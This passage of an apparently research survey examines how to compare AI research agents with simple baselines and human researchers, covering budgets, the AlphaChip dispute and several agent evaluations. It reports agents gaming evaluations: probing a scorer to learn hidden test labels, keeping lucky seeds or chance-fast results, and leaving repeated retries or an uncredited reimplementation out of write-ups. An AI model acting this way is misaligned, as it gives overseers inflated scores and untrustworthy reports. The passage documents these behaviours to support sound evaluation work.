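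Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes the strongest case for the developers. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers all lie on one line. In August 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. After 650 ideas had failed, Sumner told Claude to try again. Claude then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

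METR's three objections have different force here:

- **Problem choice.** The Riemann hypothesis is famous enough that anyone could have suggested it, and Claude chose the related question that it made progress on. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that the result is evidence of AI doing research beyond solving problems that people feed it.
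- **Training.** Claude combined recent work by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri, so it relied heavily on human expertise. But in a two-by-two design, every method uses the same model and gets the same knowledge. This objection therefore affects how much credit the model deserves relative to earlier mathematicians, and leaves the comparison between methods unchanged.
- **Checking.** Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, and two outside experts examined it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) argues that checking an argument does not change where it came from. Checking does contribute to a discovery when the results go back into the search, as they did when AlphaEvolve's users closed loopholes and restarted their runs.

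The claim that Claude needed no mathematical guidance holds up well in this case. Sumner's persistence may still have mattered, since Anthropic says the encouragement seems to have helped Claude get past its initial scepticism. A script that automatically sends "keep going" would be an easy baseline for testing that.

The claim about AlphaEvolve is weaker. METR quotes *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can study many problems "without requiring extensive expert supervision for each new problem". Bäuerle and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the paper that introduced AlphaEvolve, report that in-house experts had spent months learning how to phrase problems. For the kissing number, these experts found that AlphaEvolve did better when it improved a set of points and a time-limited search program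 together. The team wrote such lessons into the prompt of an assistant that now helps new users set up experiments. Each new problem may need less expertise partly because the experts' lessons are already built into the tool.

Davis had raised this doubt in June 2025. AlphaEvolve's users can adjust the prompts, the feedback and the way the system scores candidates, and finding good settings may take considerable experience. Davis concluded that nobody outside Google could tell how powerful the system was "out of the box".

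Experts are also still involved in some of the largest results. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found by working with Claude. He shared millions of lines of Lean code to verify it. Comparing this with Sumner's attempt doesn't show what Alpöge's expertise added, because Claude may have improved between August and November.

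### What developers need to disclose

Gideoni and colleagues ask developers who announce a discovery to disclose the domain knowledge and search setup behind it. Davis also asked the AlphaEvolve team how much human time and computation it used and how many attempts it made with different settings, for failures as well as successes. With the right details, others can run the missing comparisons.

| What people supplied | What to publish | What others can then test |
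|---|---|---|
| Problem | Every problem tried, including failures | Another method's success rate on the same list |
| Formulation | The exact format of a candidate, and earlier versions | Every method on the old and new formulations |
| Evaluator | The code, its tolerances and any loophole fixes | Other methods under identical scoring |
| Starting program | The program and its score | The same search from a trivial program |
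| Hints | The full prompt, including the system message | Each method with and without the hints |
| Help during the run | A log of messages, restarts and rule changes | An automatic script in place of the person |
| Later edits | Each change, with scores before and after | The same edits on a baseline's program |

Prime Intellect released its agents' notes, scripts, settings and about 10,000 run logs, which covers much of this list. Kravatskiy and colleagues published annotated versions of their edits.

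Mathematical proofs often have no score, so the two-by-two design is harder to apply to them. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), a mathematics paper that used Google's Co-Scientist, instead lists for each component what the AI proposed and what the mathematician contributed. For one result, the AI suggested directions, while the mathematician supplied or substantially repaired the arguments. The paper does not treat a figure such as "80% from the AI" as a measurement, because such estimates are subjective.

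Others also need access to the same model. Anthropic described Sumner's prompts in detail, but outsiders couldn't rerun the August experiment with a mathematician, a script or a simpler scaffold because the version of Claude that produced the result hadn't been released.

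## When do two methods have the same budget?

The two-by-two design, like the other comparisons so far, works only if the agent and the simple method get the same resources. Two methods can use the same amount of one resource and very different amounts of another. In the $20 comparison on nine mathematical problems, simple sampling finished in one to three hours and code evolution took about ten. If the budget had been set in hours instead of dollars, simple sampling could have run three to ten times as long, at a cost of $60 to $200.

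| Unit | Where it works well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Laboratory experiments and other searches where each trial is expensive | The cost of choosing each trial, and differences in size between trials |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single additions and multiplications a computer performs | Adding up very different kinds of computation | Time spent moving data or waiting |
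| GPU hours | Training neural networks | The type of GPU, work on ordinary processors, and calls to models on a company's servers |
| Tokens | Comparing scaffolds around the same model | The size of the model, and the cost of running what it writes |
| Money | Mixtures of model calls, computers and materials | Discounts, price changes and usually staff time |
| Wall-clock time | Work with a deadline | The number of machines running at once |

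The autoresearch study shows that budgets that are equal in one unit can be unequal in another. Ferreira and colleagues gave each method 24 hours, in which random search ran 568 trials on average and TPE ran 317. But more than half of random search's trials quickly ran out of memory and crashed, so it completed only about 250, compared with about 282 for TPE. If both methods had been stopped at 300 trials, random search would have had about 13 hours of training and TPE about 23.

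Ferreira and colleagues deliberately excluded the time language models spent writing from the 24-hour budget, to separate the quality of a search from the overhead of running the model. By their measure, classical methods needed roughly a quarter of the code-editing agent's time to find a configuration about as good. The real gap must be larger, because this measure leaves out the agent's writing time.

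By a rough estimate, including inference would barely change a comparison matched by computation, but it could halve the number of trials the agent completes in a real day. Each new version of the script could take up to 16,384 tokens. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the longest reply takes just under 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Five minutes of training on that GPU takes around 10¹⁷, so the reply adds about 1% to the computation. But at 50 tokens a second, writing the reply would take longer than the five-minute trial itself.

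### Adding up the computation

One formula covers both kinds of computation:

total FLOPs = trials × FLOPs per trial + tokens × FLOPs per token

For random search, the second term is zero. Suppose random search needs 10,000 trials to reach a target score and an agent needs 200. The agent reads and writes 20,000 tokens per trial, using a large model that takes 10¹² FLOPs per token.

| | Random search | Agent |
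|---|---|---|
| Trials | 10,000 | 200 |
| Tokens | 0 | 4 million |
| Total FLOPs, if a trial takes 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total FLOPs, if a trial takes 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The agent needs 50 times fewer trials than random search, whether the trials are small or large. When trials are small, it still uses four times as much computation, because nearly all of its FLOPs go into the language model. When each trial trains a neural network for several minutes, the agent uses about 40 times less computation than random search. The two methods use the same amount when a trial takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, roughly one second of work for a modern GPU.

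Circle packing falls well below that point. A packing program that runs for five minutes on one ordinary processor core performs perhaps 3 × 10¹² operations, so an agent that runs fewer packing trials is cutting the part of the search that uses little compute.

The formula is hard to apply to the strongest models because the companies that sell them rarely publish the models' sizes. Researchers then have to measure the budget in tokens or money.

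### Tokens, prices and teams of agents

Tokens are a fair unit when every method calls the same model, but they can mislead when the models differ. *AstaBench* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, tests agents on more than 2,400 problems in scientific research, such as finding papers and analysing data. It reports that OpenAI's o3 cost six to ten times as much per token as Google's Gemini Flash. Yet the same simple agent cost four times as much per problem with Gemini Flash as with o3 and scored half as well, because with Gemini Flash it often took more steps or got stuck in loops.

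Measuring budgets in money works in this case, but prices change, so Ai2 logs how many tokens each agent used and recalculates every agent's cost from one price list. The costs still depend on details of the test. When Ai2 reworded the instructions for its paper-search tasks, the general agents' costs on those tasks roughly doubled.

The leaderboard plots score against cost, so readers can look for agents that no other agent beats on both. A simple agent with GPT-5 mini scored 31% at $0.04 per problem. The same agent with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost a cent less and scored 20%. The best score, 53%, went to Ai2's own specialised agent.

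Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) compare their benchmark, *AstaBench*, with ten others and say that only three of those account for cost at all. They consider this a serious gap because anyone can raise an agent's accuracy by running it many times and taking a majority vote. For example, an agent that gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right will get about 68% right if it answers each question five times and its errors are independent.

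Voting is therefore a good baseline for teams of agents. If a team of five uses as many tokens as five separate runs, it has to beat 68% before the teamwork deserves any credit. Each member usually also has to read the shared notes, so a team can use far more tokens than its step count suggests.

The proof searches described earlier provide little evidence in favor of using teams of agents. Helper agents made no difference in one, and a shared database usually raised the cost in another. Teams may be better suited to work that splits naturally into independent parts, such as a literature search.

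### Costs before the run

A budget normally covers only the run itself. Before the run, people trained the language model, built the agent, tried out settings and perhaps threw away failed runs. When they pay a cost only once, they can divide it among the problems that benefit:

cost per problem = one-off costs ÷ number of problems + cost of one run

Training a general-purpose language model is very expensive, but that cost can be left out when comparing an agent with a simple method that calls the same model, because both benefit equally from the training. Random search and solvers don't benefit from it. However, solvers are built on decades of work that isn't counted in their budgets either, so leaving out both that work and the model's training seems reasonable. The case for leaving out training is weaker when a model was trained specially for one task, because the baseline doesn't benefit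 and the cost may be spread over few problems.

The budget also includes the one-off work of building the agent. Ai2's specialised agent scored about 10 percentage points more than the next best, a simple agent with GPT-5, but Ai2 acknowledges that its agent took much more engineering, which the leaderboard's cost per problem doesn't include. A stricter comparison would spend as many engineering hours improving the simple agent, or at least report the hours.

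Tuning costs are easier to match. Suppose a developer tries 30 combinations of prompts and settings at $20 each, then reports a final run that also cost $20. Giving an untuned baseline $20 would match the final run but leave out the $600 spent on tuning. The baseline should also get 30 tuning attempts, ideally on practice problems that don't appear in the final test.

Failed runs belong in the budget too, as the h1 proof attempts showed.

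### The dispute over chip placement

All of these questions came up in a long argument over a Google system that lays out computer chips. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory, and up to millions of small cells. Engineers have to decide where each macro goes. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that their method produces a layout in under six hours, a task that had taken engineers months.

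The method, which Google later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning. A neural network places the macros one at a time, receives a score for the finished layout and is updated to improve its later scores. The score is a proxy cost, where lower is better, that combines wire length, density and congestion. It stands in for the power, speed and area that engineers measure after commercial software has completed the design.

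Google's team compared the method with human designers and with simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Annealing also accepts some changes for the worse, but fewer as the search goes on. In the preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), annealing used the same inputs and score as the neural network. A production team made the human layouts, refining them over several weeks with commercial software.

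The six hours exclude pretraining, in which the network practised for 48 hours on 20 other blocks. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares this to the way human experts improve with experience. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply to critics, reports that on the open-source Ariane processor, an untrained network took 48 hours to approach what a pretrained one produced in six. With the same hardware throughout, pretraining and placing one block would take 54 hours, against 48 without pretraining. Two blocks would take 60 hours against 96. Pretraining therefore saves time from the second block on, and a company that designs dozens of blocks can reasonably quote six hours.

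Critics argued that the baselines were weak. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) claimed that Google's method did worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. Markov relied on an unpublished internal Google study, which used a stronger version of annealing, and on *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023).

Both sides had a stake in the result. Goldie and colleagues invented the method, and they point out that Markov co-wrote the unpublished study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They also point out that a Google committee found the study's experiments didn't support its conclusions.

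Their main complaint was that Cheng and colleagues hadn't run the published method. Cheng and colleagues answered in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025.

| | Google, 2021 | First assessment, 2023 | Updated assessment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 48 hours on 20 blocks | None | Google's released pretrained model, plus the team's own attempts |
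| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Jobs collecting training data | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |
| Simulated annealing | Three kinds of move | 320 parallel searches for 12.5 hours | 80 parallel searches that share their best layouts, for under 12 hours |

The strongest objection was about pretraining, since the method is meant to learn from earlier chips. The objections about hardware were weaker. Cheng and colleagues point out that Google researchers had themselves recommended eight GPUs in a 2022 paper and described extra collection jobs as a way to speed up training.

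The 2023 results also show why the unit matters. Communications of the ACM reported Markov's figures for the time each method took: 32.31 hours for Google's method, 12.5 hours for annealing and 0.05 hours for a commercial tool, all on very different machines. Cheng and colleagues later counted one GPU as ten ordinary processors, following the 2021 paper. On that conversion, annealing used slightly more computation than Google's method (4,000 processor-hours against about 3,400), although it took less than half the time.

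The updated assessment removed this ambiguity, because its annealing needs a quarter as many processors. The table compares the two methods on the 45 nm version of the BlackParrot processor. The dollar figures are the hours multiplied by the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues give, $33.06 an hour for AlphaChip's machines and $3.21 an hour for annealing's.

| | Pretrained AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Ratio |
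|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock hours | 64.0 | 11.2 | 6 |
| Processor-hours | 21,507 | 896 | 24 |
| Cloud price | $2,116 | $36 | 59 |
| Proxy cost (lower is better) | 0.970 | 0.878 | |
| Total wire length | 33.2 m | 28.9 m | |

Depending on how the budget is measured, AlphaChip used 6, 24 or 59 times as much as annealing. Part of this gap arose because Google complained that the critics had stopped training too early, and they responded by training for 400 iterations, twice the suggested number. Stopping at 200 would roughly halve the ratios. But annealing used less of every resource and still got a better proxy cost and shorter wires, so changing the unit can't reverse the result. AlphaChip did better on one important measure, total timing violation, which is the amount by which signals arrive too late. Its total was about half that of annealing.

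Across nine test cases, annealing had a better proxy cost than pretrained AlphaChip on six and shorter wires on seven. AlphaChip's three wins on proxy cost all came from the design with the most macros, but annealing won again on an enlarged version of Ariane with even more macros. AlphaChip had smaller timing violations in more than half of the cases. On the two larger designs, human experts who spent under 12 hours on each layout beat AlphaChip on the final chip measurements in five of six cases. The commercial tool produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases, taking under two hours each time.

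The new runs also partly support Google's claims about pretraining. On BlackParrot, the pretrained network's layout had 31% shorter wires than that of a network trained from scratch. The pretrained network also succeeded on two of the largest test cases, where training from scratch failed. But on the ordinary Ariane design, the two networks took about the same time to reach a good layout, and Cheng and colleagues did not find the large time saving that Google reports. Pretraining narrowed the gap with annealing, but annealing still did better.

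The critics' comparison still has two weaknesses. First, they improved their annealing between the two assessments, which lowered its proxy cost by up to 26%, but ran AlphaChip mostly on its default settings. Google's engineers might get more out of AlphaChip with equal tuning effort, although Google had also updated the code for two and a half years. Second, the table leaves out the hours used by failed runs, so it understates how long AlphaChip would take a user. The same network with the same settings and seed could learn successfully in one run and fail in the next, so Cheng and colleagues restarted failed runs at least twice.

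Google's best evidence comes from its own chips. In a blind study in May 2020, engineers ranked anonymous layouts for 20 blocks of Google's AI processors. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties, and it produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of these chips. Goldie and colleagues also cite the addendum that *Nature* published in 2024 after investigating the criticism, and they say it upheld the paper.

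But the blocks are private, and the blind study did not include simulated annealing. On public designs, the evidence favors annealing whichever unit is used to measure the budget. It is not known whether annealing would also win on Google's own blocks, but Google could find out for around $720 by running the 2025 version on all 20, at about $36 a block.

### How often papers report cost

The chip dispute lasted years partly because the original paper's critics couldn't obtain all of its code and data. Most papers in AI for science don't even report the cost. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collected 2,507 comparisons between computational methods from 268 papers in 27 disciplines. Most of the AI methods are neural networks that analyse data or replace simulations, so the survey covers a broader field than research agents.

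| Field | Comparisons that give cost as a number |
|---|---|
| Life sciences | 52% |
| Engineering | 52% |
| Physical modelling | 48% |
| Environment and agriculture | 35% |
| Earth and space sciences | 33% |
| Economics and finance | 13% |
| All, including mixed fields | 45% |

By contrast, 87% of the comparisons give performance as a number. The true rate of cost reporting is probably lower than 45%, because Manso and colleagues kept only papers that gave at least some indication of cost. Of the 880 papers they screened, 268 met all their conditions. The papers that report cost use 239 different measures of it, so few of them can be compared directly.

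Missing costs matter because AI is often more expensive. When AI replaced a traditional statistical method, it performed better but cost more in 60% of cases, and performed worse and cost more in 24%. Where both costs were available as numbers, AI cost about ten times as much on average. Compared with scientific simulations, AI was about 600 times cheaper on average, though weak simulation baselines like those McGreivy and Hakim found may inflate that figure.

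Manso and colleagues checked whether authors hide unflattering costs. Papers gave numerical costs about equally often whether or not the AI method performed better (p = 0.81). This doesn't rule out that authors omit costs when the costs themselves look bad, because the test compared cost reporting with performance.

In the survey, numerical figures for resource use are available for 46% of the comparisons with simulations, where AI usually uses fewer resources, but for only 36% of those with statistical methods, where it usually uses more. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It could come from selective reporting, or from the fact that people who run simulations routinely record how long they take.

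## What would human researchers have achieved with the same time and money?

When people hear that an agent has made a discovery, they usually compare the agent with a human researcher, but that is the most awkward baseline to run. A human baseline takes days or weeks of expert work, while random search needs only computer time. Researchers also seldom log the hours they spend on a problem.

Researchers have compared agents with people in three ways. The most direct is to give both the same task and score them. A cheaper way is to estimate what past human progress on a problem cost and how much progress the agent's budget would have bought at that price. The third is to hide from the agent a result that people have already reached and measure how close the agent gets to it. Similar agents look much better than people in some of these comparisons and very poor in others.

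### Two researchers and nine agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a very large win for agents on a problem from AI safety research. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers study a small version of this problem with two language models. A weak model, the teacher, labels examples and often gets them wrong. A stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

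The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score of the same student trained on correct labels. The PGR is 0.75 if the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of them reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. The table compares each side's resources. The human hours are based on an assumed eight-hour day for both authors, and the human cost on an assumed rate of $150 an hour, roughly what a junior AI researcher earns.

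| | Human side | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Working hours | About 112 | 800 |
| Cost | About $16,800, plus computing | About $18,000, including computing |
| Job | Tune four published methods | Invent and test new methods |
| Starting point | The published methods | The authors' code for those methods |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

By this rough estimate the two sides cost about the same, although the agents worked seven times as many hours. Their tasks were much less comparable. The authors were setting up a reference point for their own agents, so they had little reason to spend another week on it, and they weren't trying to invent anything. The agents could start from the authors' finished code. So the 0.23 measures how well older methods do after a week of tuning, not what two researchers would have come up with if someone had given them $18,000 and asked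 them to beat those methods.

The agents also had human help with ideas. In the run that reached 0.97, the team gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. In a second run without assigned directions, nine agents soon settled on a few approaches such as self-training, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Some of the credit for 0.97 therefore belongs to the people who wrote the directions.

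Another difference was that the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, although the team had removed the correct labels from their computers. On a test set of n examples with two possible labels each, an agent can submit its predictions, change one and submit again. If the score rises, the new label is correct, and if it falls, the old one was. After n + 1 submissions, the agent would know every label without having learned anything about the problem. Wen and colleagues found agents doing this for the five examples the agents were least sure of. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

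These tricks inflated the scores, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. Five looked-up labels are unlikely to matter much. Wen and colleagues also describe five quite different methods that the agents found, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93, so even the worst scored more than twice as high as the human-tuned baseline. One of the simplest, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. Wen and colleagues had already tuned a method that uses only the confident labels, so a researcher told to look for something new might well have tried the agents' version within a few days.

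Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new data sets for checking mathematical answers and checking code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method beat the human-tuned baselines on both tasks, while the other worked for mathematics but failed for code. They also tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78, on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects that it didn't extract a good enough signal from the large model, and it tried only one simple way of doing so. Still, this first attempt did not give the company a better training method it could use.

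The study is good evidence that agents can raise their scores quickly when scoring is automatic and experiments are short (each training run took under two hours). It's weaker evidence for Wen and colleagues' summary that agents beat human researchers, because the people in the comparison had a different job.

### People working with an older model

By late 2026, the realistic alternative to a new model is usually a researcher with last year's model, rather than one with no AI. Evaluators can compare the two directly by giving them the same task.

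METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. This is the horizontal gap between two best-so-far curves, and 8 / 4.4 gives a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

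Some participants will be better engineers than others, a problem that the weak-to-strong study did not solve. Random assignment spreads the better engineers across both groups by chance, so expertise shouldn't favour either model on average. Both groups also had the same task and the same number of hours.

The pilot measures how much more people get done with one model than with another. Every participant had an AI model, so the pilot can't show what people would have managed alone, or what Fable 5 would have managed without them. It also covers only one task, making a script faster, where progress is easy to measure.

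### Putting a price on past human work

Nobody can recruit dozens of experts and ask them to repeat two years of work, but for some problems the original work is publicly documented, and researchers can estimate what it cost.

One such problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 records by April 2026. In July 2026, METR used this history to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people overtake the agent. If g(x) is the percentage speed-up that the agent has found after spending x dollars, and C is what people need to spend for a speed-up of 1%, then the horizon x* is where

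g(x*) = x* / C

Below x* the agent has achieved more than people would have for the same money, and above it less. This definition only works if the agent runs out of ideas faster than people do. In earlier benchmarks that gave agents and people the same research-engineering problems, agents were ahead on small budgets and behind on large ones.

METR's estimate of C is $2,500, and it came from three steps:

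1. METR interviewed two contributors, who between them held 25 of the 82 records. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% speed-up, or about 14 hours per 1%.
2. A language model read the code changes and discussion behind each record and estimated the hours of work. Its average for recent records was about 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR scaled the estimate up to about 16 hours.
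3. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The figures of 14 and 16 hours don't independently confirm each other, because the correction in the second step uses the answers from the first. The correction factor is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the price anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of reading and experiments, while the model's estimate was 7 hours, based on the small piece of code that resulted.

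The estimate leaves out several costs, most of which would raise it. One contributor estimated spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, on top of the hours for particular records. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the interviewed records took on average. The estimate also leaves out people who tried and never set a record, and researchers elsewhere who published ideas that contributors borrowed. Contributors' computing costs are missing too, but they are small. The same person spent about $3,000 on GPUs for all 18 records, or $170 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour per record.

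METR then ran agents built on six models, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to about $10,000 on model calls and GPU time over five days. The agents' own measurements showed progress for all six, but training times are noisy and the agents had kept results that were fast by chance. When METR ran the claimed improvements again, at least 40 times each, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two results were speed-ups of about 1.5% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% from GPT-5.5.

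At $2,500 per 1% of speed-up, human researchers would have achieved a 4% speed-up with $10,000. Opus 4.8 is therefore about 2.5 percentage points behind them at that budget, though it was level with them at $3,300.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed human price, and METR tried three prices. Dividing each horizon by its price gives the speed-up the agent had reached when people caught up.

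| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speed-up | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold change in the price of human work changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, because the agent made a small gain almost immediately, then spent heavily on experiments before finding larger ones. If human work is cheap, people overtake the agent during that expensive stretch. At higher prices, the agent has time to make its larger gains and reach a plateau, after which the horizon grows in proportion to the price. The $14,400 figure is higher than the agents' $10,000 budget, so it assumes the plateau would have continued.

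METR argues that the speed-up at the crossing point is more robust than the dollar figure, and the speed-up hardly changes between the two higher prices. At $1,000, however, it falls by more than 90%. Including the missing costs would mostly raise the human price, so the $1,000 row is the least plausible of the three, and $3,300 probably understates Opus 4.8's horizon.

However, not every gain was worth keeping. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the agents' changes. The maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves speed-ups of about 0.9% and 0.5%. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the model reached the target quality. The maintainer described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs", useful for this model but unlikely to help with others, though they praised GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code.

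The horizon also overstates how much money an agent saves. Suppose an agent reaches a 1% speed-up after $500 and 1.3% after $3,250, while human work costs $2,500 per 1%. The agent's horizon is $3,250, because people would also need $3,250 to reach 1.3%. But it makes sense to stop the agent at $500, when it has done $2,500 worth of human work and saved $2,000. The remaining $2,750 buys another 0.3%, which people would deliver for $750. METR calls the $2,000 the cost saving, defined as the largest value of C × g(x) − x over all budgets x, where C is the human price per 1% and g(x) is the percentage speed-up the agent reaches after spending x.

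METR's agents were probably inefficient. They had 32 GPUs available throughout, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better scaffold to lower the cost but not to raise the highest speed-up by much, because the agents had run out of good ideas rather than money. The starting program already included at least one improvement made with AI, which also left less for the agents to find.

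Later models may not flatten out so soon. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on the version of the contest that counts training steps. Fable 5 was at 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 at the end of an 8.7-day run. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 3,160 to 3,042 in 6.1 days. METR (2026) judged the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with a checkable score, mainly because it did so well on a budget-limited speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. If an agent's curve ever stays above the human line at every budget, the expenditure horizon will be undefined because the two never cross.

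### A result that the agent has not seen

The speedrun has thousands of possible small improvements. Much research instead depends on one new idea, and there is no standard figure for the time and money needed to find one. The third design asks agents to find something as good as an idea that people have already had.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarise an evaluation called InnovationEval from the research group Epoch AI. The hidden result was a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen the paper. Each got a strong existing training method as its baseline, 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent something better. The score is a fraction, like the PGR:

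share of the gain = (agent's method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline)

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and when Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains from outside the rules, the share fell to 15%. Fable 5's share was 2%, effectively no improvement. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well, and their write-ups mostly left this out. Sol's method also seems to copy existing techniques it had access to.

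Newer models came out before Epoch finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. They were therefore no longer good tests of invention, but they could show how well agents carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. None of these models matched the paper's result. So at least part of the agents' shortfall comes from difficulty carrying out an idea, and the 15% doesn't measure creativity alone.

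This comparison favors the human researchers because SDPO worked well enough to publish, while researchers who spent similar amounts on ideas that failed are left out. Suppose one human project in five finds a method as good as SDPO and the other four find nothing. The average human project would then achieve 20% of SDPO's gain, and an agent that achieved 15% would come close to that average. Those numbers are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, because Epoch's design has no human group working from the same starting point with 3,000 GPU-hours. The design also rests on a single paper so far.

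*ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents in a similar way on problems from several published papers. In one run, an agent beat the solution from a paper that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected as a Spotlight in 2025. Agents did this so unreliably that the one success is weak evidence of how a typical run would go. The commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex showed a similar gap between their best and typical runs.

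Both of these evaluations still depend on a numerical metric. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, relied on expert judgment instead. They took the central research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent without the paper. The papers' own authors then graded what the agent wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models take on. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

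Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model calls, additional GPU credits and full internet access. On the conference's scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the authors gave the two papers a 2 and a 1. In their written reviews, they criticized badly motivated data and experiments, unreadable prose and conclusions that didn't follow.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and fixed almost every technical problem without help. They also proposed hypotheses close to the authors' original ones and found a few minor results that interested the authors. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked data sets, where the ideas failed, and dropped them within about ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents then wrote up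 negative results. AI reviewers, including a separate copy of the agent, raised many of the same objections as the human graders, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

Both agents in this study finished with more than half of their generous model budget left, although the researchers had encouraged them to spend it. Equal budgets can therefore lead to very unequal spending. METR tried to prevent this with a scaffold that told agents to keep going.

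The grading had obvious weaknesses. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months answering the same question in their own way, and in some cases were co-authors of the study, so some bias against the agents' approach is likely. But bias alone doesn't easily explain two clear rejections with the same complaints, and another run with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, failed in nearly all the same ways.

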